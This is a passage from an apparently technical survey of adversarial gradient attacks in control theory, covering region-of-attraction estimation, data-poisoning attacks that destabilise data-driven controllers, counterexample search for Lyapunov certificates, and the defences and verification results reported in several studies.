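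The level c is necessary because a persistent error keeps the state from settling at the equilibrium. The proof must also show that V cannot rise from below c to above it, and that the next state is always in the box. The proof then guarantees that every run from S ends up where V ≤ c and stays there. For the tanh policy with ε = 0.1, every run that starts between −3 and 3 ends up within about 0.12 of zero.

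Neither nominal stability nor boundedness under attack implies the other. The linear loop with gain 2.1 has a valid proof of nominal stability, but it can amplify alternating errors by a factor of 21, which may push the state out of S. The policy with the ripple stays bounded under attack, but its equilibrium is unstable.

The certificates of Yang and colleagues and of Li and colleagues are nominal. Yang and colleagues state that their output-feedback analysis includes uncertainty only in the initial conditions, so it treats even the lidar readings as exact. Yin and colleagues allow uncertainty, but they require it to be zero when its input is zero. An error of up to 10% of the steering command meets this requirement because it shrinks to zero with the command, but an FGSM attack with a fixed budget does not shrink this way.

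A verifier could check the attacked condition by treating the perturbation as an additional input, with one dimension for each reading. The verifier's input would then have four dimensions instead of two for the pendulum with full state feedback, and 14 instead of eight for the quadrotor with lidar. For an Atari policy, the perturbation would add 28,224 dimensions. Using the policy's Lipschitz constant to convert the perturbation into an error in the action avoids the extra dimensions, but usually gives a looser bound.

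## Gradient attacks as a search for instability

A gradient attack is much faster than a verifier, but only the verifier can prove stability. If the loss measures instability, the attack can search for evidence that a loop is unstable or that a proposed proof of stability is wrong. It doesn't have to change sensor readings or target the policy's action.

| What the search changes | What it tries to increase |
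|---|---|
| The initial state | The distance from the equilibrium after T steps |
| The recorded data from which a designer computes the controller | The largest eigenvalue magnitude of the closed loop |
| The state at which a certificate must hold | The violation of the Lyapunov or dissipation condition |

### The initial state

Havens and colleagues let the attacker choose the initial state ξ and leave the readings unperturbed. The loss is the squared distance from the equilibrium after T steps, L(ξ) = ‖x[T]‖². They use this loss to estimate the region of attraction.

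1. Choose a radius r.
2. Search the ball ‖ξ‖ ≤ r for the initial state with the highest loss.
3. If the highest loss found is at most a small tolerance δ, accept the ball and try a larger radius. Otherwise, try a smaller one.
4. Keep halving the range of possible radii until it is narrow enough.

The search can use ordinary PGD, but Havens and colleagues mostly use an update that always puts ξ on the surface of the ball:

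ξ ← r · ∇L(ξ) / ‖∇L(ξ)‖₂.

This is the ℓ2 version of FGSM with the radius as the budget and the equilibrium as the clean input. If a box replaces the ball, the update becomes ξ ← r · sign(∇L(ξ)), which is the FGSM formula repeated with a new gradient at each step. The search can't start at the equilibrium because the gradient is zero there.

Ordinary PGD becomes slow when T is large, because converging runs end close to zero, so the gradient is tiny. The update above uses only the gradient's direction, and on a pendulum it converged equally fast for every T tested.

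If the plant's equations are unknown, the attacker can estimate the gradient by finite differences in the initial state. The pendulum's state has only two variables, so each estimate takes three simulations, even for the policy that receives two colour images, or 42,336 numbers.

#### Comparison with a proven region

For a pendulum policy that receives the state, Havens and colleagues reused a network for which Yin and colleagues had already used sector bounds to prove a region of attraction. The attack's two estimates, one circular and one elliptical, both contained the proven ellipse and were several times larger in area. Sector bounds are conservative, so a larger estimate is plausible but unproven. The estimates for the image-based policy were similar.

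They then estimated the radius for a cart that balances a pole with one or two links.

| Plant | Policy that receives the state | Policy that receives images |
|---|---|---|
| One link | 0.181 | 0.283 |
| Two links | 0.034 | 0.077 |

For the single link, simulations showed that both balls contain states outside the true region of attraction. Havens and colleagues give two possible reasons.

The first is the finite test, which used T = 200 and δ = 0.1 and so accepts any run that ends within 0.316 of the equilibrium. Every starting state in either ball is closer than that, so a run could drift outward for 200 steps and still pass.

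The second is the search, which can stop at a local maximum of the loss and miss a bad initial state. The radius then increases when it should decrease. Finding one bad state is enough to reject a ball, but correctly accepting a ball requires finding the highest loss anywhere in it.

The one-variable plant isolates the effect of the finite test because its worst initial state is easy to find exactly. With δ = 0.01, a run passes if it ends within 0.1 of zero.

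| Steps T | Estimated radius: gain 0.7, action limited to 1 | Estimated radius: gain 0.1, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.81 | 0.0149 |
| 40 | 4.995 | 0.0022 |
| 100 | 5.000 | 0.000007 |
| True value | 5 | 0 |

The first loop is stable, but its estimated radius starts too low because some converging runs have not settled after 20 steps. The second loop is unstable, yet every finite test gives it a positive radius. Repeating the test with a larger T distinguishes the two, because the first loop's estimate levels off while the second's keeps shrinking.

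A longer run does not always help. Under the policy with a ripple, u = −0.7y + 0.02 sin(50y), the state settles about 0.04 from zero, so it passes with δ = 0.01 however long the run is. Only a smaller tolerance, such as δ = 0.001, shows that the equilibrium is unstable. Havens and colleagues prove that the estimate of the region becomes exact if T first grows without limit and δ then shrinks to zero, provided the search makes no errors.

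#### Up to 1,000 state variables

To test larger plants, they used a system with a known region of attraction:

dx/dt = −(1 − xᵀMx)x.

Here M is a positive definite matrix, and the state converges to zero exactly when it starts with xᵀMx < 1. They generated ten random examples for each of several sizes between 2 and 500 state variables, and one example with 1,000. The estimated radius stayed close to the true one but tended to be slightly too large, which they attribute to their choice of δ. The largest case took less than four hours on a laptop.

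The neural certificates of Yang and colleagues, by comparison, reached only eight dimensions. But this plant is unusually easy to search because it has no neural network and every run moves along a straight line through the origin. A neural policy on a plant with 1,000 state variables could have many more local maxima.

### The design data

An attacker can also act before the controller exists. *Adversarial Attacks to Direct Data-driven Control for Destabilization* (Sasahara, 2023) studies a design method that computes a controller directly from recorded states and actions, without first fitting a model of the plant. The plant, x[t+1] = Ax[t] + Bu[t], and the controller, u = Kx, are both linear, so there is no neural network.

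The loop is unstable if the spectral radius ρ(A + BK), the largest magnitude of its eigenvalues, is above 1. Let D be the recorded data and K(D) the controller that the design method computes from them. The directed gradient sign method (DGSM) changes the data by

Δ = ε · sign(∇ρ(A + BK(D))),

where the gradient is with respect to the recorded numbers. The 2023 version tries each eigenvalue in turn and increases ε until one of them leaves the unit circle.

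DGSM corrupts the data used to compute a controller, not the input of a running network. The controller then receives correct readings during operation, but the loop still diverges. An FGSM test of a finished policy therefore cannot establish whether its design method would survive DGSM.

For example, suppose the designer of a controller for the one-variable plant does not know its growth factor of 1.2. In an experiment without control, the state goes from 1 to 1.2. The designer divides the second reading by the first and sets the gain 0.5 below the result, which gives k = 0.7 and a loop that halves the state at each step. An attacker with ε = 0.3 raises the first reading to 1.3 and lowers the second to 0.9. The designer then calculates a growth factor of 0.69 and chooses k = 0.19, so the state grows by about 1% per step.

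#### How small the changes can be

Sasahara's experiments needed much smaller changes relative to the data. On an inverted pendulum, DGSM destabilised 80% of the loops with perturbations about a tenth of the size needed with random signs. In another example, all three eigenvalues had magnitudes below 0.03 with clean data, and the attack moved one of them to 1.012.

*Adversarial Destabilization Attacks to Direct Data-Driven Control* (Sasahara, 2025) added an iterative version, I-DGSM, which takes up to about 50 steps along the gradient itself and clips the perturbation after each one. One test used a model of three connected water tanks and changed the data by at most 0.5% of its amplitude.

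| Loop | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Tanks without control | 0.97, 0.96, 0.90 |
| Controller from clean data | 0.0012, 0.0003, 0.0001 |
| Controller from attacked data | 1.0016, 0.4723, 0.1550 |

The tanks are stable without any controller, but the attack led the design method to produce one that made them unstable. The unstable part of the state grows by 0.16% per step. At ten steps per second, it takes about 43 seconds to double, so a short trial of the new controller could easily fail to reveal the instability. Anyone who knows A and B can find the fault immediately from the closed-loop eigenvalues, but the design method is meant to work without knowing A and B.

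On four of six linear plants, I-DGSM achieved a success rate similar to that of uniform random noise with perturbations about a tenth as large. On the other two, its perturbations were about a hundredth as large. Each recording was short, with twice as many steps as the plant had states and inputs combined, which came to 12 steps for the tanks. Sasahara also derives a condition that guarantees stability if the perturbation is small enough compared with the data. This condition is easier to meet when the experiment excites the plant strongly in every direction.

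The gradient is harder to compute than in ordinary FGSM because the controller is the solution of an optimisation problem. Estimating it by finite differences took between 42 and 100 seconds, since the problem has to be solved again for every recorded number. Sasahara instead differentiated the conditions that the optimal solution satisfies, which took less than half a second.

The attacker needs to know the plant, the design method and the data, but an attacker without the data can simulate a recording and compute the perturbation on that. In the 2025 tests this required perturbations 10 to 100 times as large, though it usually still worked better than noise. Keeping the recordings secret is therefore a useful but incomplete defence.

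#### Defences and their costs

Sasahara tested two defences in 2025. The first adds a penalty to the design problem that draws the controller towards the one a designer would get by fitting a plant model with least squares. The second computes a controller that provably stabilises the plant for every perturbation within the budget. The table gives budgets relative to the size of the data. It gives the cost as a multiple of the optimal controller's cost, at the largest budget for which the second method found a controller.

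| Plant | Budget in the penalty test | Attack success, weak penalty | Attack success, strong penalty | Largest budget with a proof | Cost with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor position | 0.001 | 100% | 30% | 0.00001 | 1.42 |
| Suspension | 0.0001 | 100% | 0% | 0.0001 | 5.62 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.001 | 100% | 5% | 0.0001 | 1.38 |
| Aircraft pitch | 0.00001 | 100% | 0% | 0.00001 | 3.21 |
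| Ball and beam | 0.001 | 100% | 5% | 0.001 | 2.86 |
| Three tanks | 0.01 | 100% | 30% | 0.0001 | 1.01 |

The strong penalty left the cost essentially optimal when the data contained random noise. But its success rates come from 20 attacked trials per plant, and a better attack might do more damage. The proof covers every attack within its budget. On three plants, that budget was as large as the one in the penalty test, but the cost was roughly three to six times optimal. On the other three, the budget was smaller.

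The 2023 study compared this penalty with one that directly limits the effect of data errors. With nearly equal control performance, the second penalty left fewer unstable loops at every perturbation size tested.

### The certificate

The third kind of search looks for a state where a proposed Lyapunov function V fails to decrease. Chang and colleagues fed such states, called counterexamples, back into training, a method known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The part of the procedure that searches for counterexamples is called the falsifier. Yaghoubi and Fainekos made a related proposal in 2018, which was to add the inputs found by their gradient search to the controller's training set.

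#### What a counterexample refutes

A counterexample shows that this V is not a valid certificate on this region. It doesn't show that the loop is unstable. Take the system

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂

and the candidate V = x₁² + x₂². At x₁ = x₂ = 10, V rises at a rate of 1,600, so the candidate fails. Yet every run of this system converges to zero. From that starting point, x₁ climbs to about 8,100 while x₂ decays, and only then falls.

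*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the same system with a small ReLU network as V. Such a network is linear on each of finitely many regions, so the verifier checks the regions one by one. The first candidate divided the box from −10 to 10 into 16 regions and violated the conditions in ten of them, although the runs shown in the paper converge. The verifier returned counterexamples from those regions for further training. With a slightly larger network, the whole procedure produced a certificate in 8.3 seconds.

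Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking a certificate of this type is co-NP-complete. A single state, which can be checked quickly, is enough to show that a candidate is wrong, but there is in general no known short proof that a candidate is right. A gradient attack can therefore be good at rejecting certificates and still be unable to confirm one.

#### Searching with signed gradients

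Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, search for counterexamples with repeated FGSM steps. They scale each state variable z to the range from −1 to 1 and apply

z ← clip(z + 0.04 · sign(∇J(z)), −1, 1)

60 times, where J measures how badly the state violates the Lyapunov conditions. The policy and V stay fixed during the search.

J is zero wherever the conditions hold with a small margin, so its gradient is zero there too. A gradient search that starts there never moves, even if a violation lies nearby. Saturated tanh neurons can also make the gradient vanish. Hu and colleagues therefore added particle swarm optimisation for a magnetic levitation system. This method needs no gradients and moves 1,000 candidate states towards the worst ones found so far.

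When these searches find nothing, the solver dReal checks the region outside a small ball around the equilibrium. Any violation it finds goes back into the training data.

Hu and colleagues' analysis inside the small ball is less rigorous. It needs an upper bound on the curvature of the closed-loop dynamics, but they use the largest value among densely sampled states, which can be too low. For the chaotic Lorenz system, the excluded ball had a radius of 0.1 and the analysis allowed up to 0.83, which leaves a large margin for error. For the levitation system, the radius was 0.04 and the limit was 0.062, so the argument would fail if the true curvature were about 55% higher than the sampled value.

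*PolarNet* (2026) describes the general scheme, which treats a controller as stable once the falsifier finds no counterexample. This is justified if the falsifier is a solver that covers the whole region. If the falsifier is PGD, which *PolarNet* describes as an approximate but more efficient search, finding no counterexample shows only that the controller survived another attack.

#### From search to proof on a pendulum

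Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, use PGD and a verifier in the same procedure. The plant is an inverted pendulum with a limited motor, and a disturbance d of up to 10% of the motor's largest torque acts on it at every step. They want to certify two conditions for every state with V(x) ≤ ρ and every permitted disturbance:

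V(x[t+1]) ≤ ρ
V(x[t+1]) − V(x[t]) ≤ s · (100²|d[t]|² − ‖e[t]‖²).

Here e contains the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and s is a positive constant that training adjusts. The first condition keeps the state in the region. The second is a dissipation inequality, which generalises the Lyapunov condition by letting the disturbance add a limited amount to V. Without a disturbance, V must fall at every step unless the pendulum is at rest at its target. The conditions cover torque disturbances but assume the readings are exact.

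Training starts from a controller and a quadratic V that come from matrix inequalities.

1. Draw random states and disturbances from a box.
2. Run PGD from random starting points to find where the conditions fail most, and store the worst points.
3. Adjust the controller and V to reduce the violations at the random and the stored points. A further term in the loss rewards a larger region.
4. When PGD has found no violation for a set number of rounds, simulate runs from a larger box and extend the training box to cover the runs that converge.
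5. Stop when the box no longer grows.

PGD is useful here because violations can occupy a sliver of the box that random samples would almost never hit. Unlike the loss J of Hu and colleagues, the quantity PGD reduces is the margin by which the conditions hold, so it can have a useful gradient even where no condition is violated.

After training, the networks stay fixed, and a bisection searches for the largest level ρ that the verifier, α,β-CROWN, can certify. At each candidate level, PGD first searches for a violation. If it finds one, the procedure rejects the level without calling the verifier. Otherwise, the verifier runs, and the level counts as certified only if it completes the proof.

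The table gives the certified area in the plane of angle and angular velocity.

| Controller and V | Method of proof | Area | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as at the start | Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | About 2 seconds |
| Both as at the start | α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 9 minutes |
| Only V trained | α,β-CROWN | 10.8 | 36 minutes |
| Both trained | α,β-CROWN | 12.5 | 32 minutes |

The final area is 78 times that of the matrix-inequality baseline. Most of the gain comes from the verifier, which certified 51 times the baseline area before any training. Adversarial training then enlarged the area by 52%.

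These areas need careful interpretation because the controller has two internal variables, and a point counts as certified if it is in the region for at least one setting of them. The check also excludes a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

In a second experiment, the torque could differ from the command by up to 25%, with no other disturbance. The certified area rose from a baseline of 0.80 with matrix inequalities to 6.0 with α,β-CROWN and 8.1 after training. The procedure took almost two hours.

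#### The gap between PGD and proof

Junnarkar and colleagues also report the area that PGD alone could not falsify in the first experiment.

| | Not falsified by PGD | Certified by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| After training both networks | 13.1 | 12.5 |

Before training, the two areas were practically the same, so PGD had found the limit of the valid region almost exactly. After training, about 5% of the area that PGD could not falsify had no proof.

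Junnarkar and colleagues attribute this gap to the verifier's bounds, which are looser for the more complicated trained V. But training had also removed the violations that PGD could find, and training against an attack can make the attack fail without removing every violation. The two areas alone aren't enough to tell whether the remaining 5% contains violations that PGD missed or only states for which the verifier's bounds were too loose.
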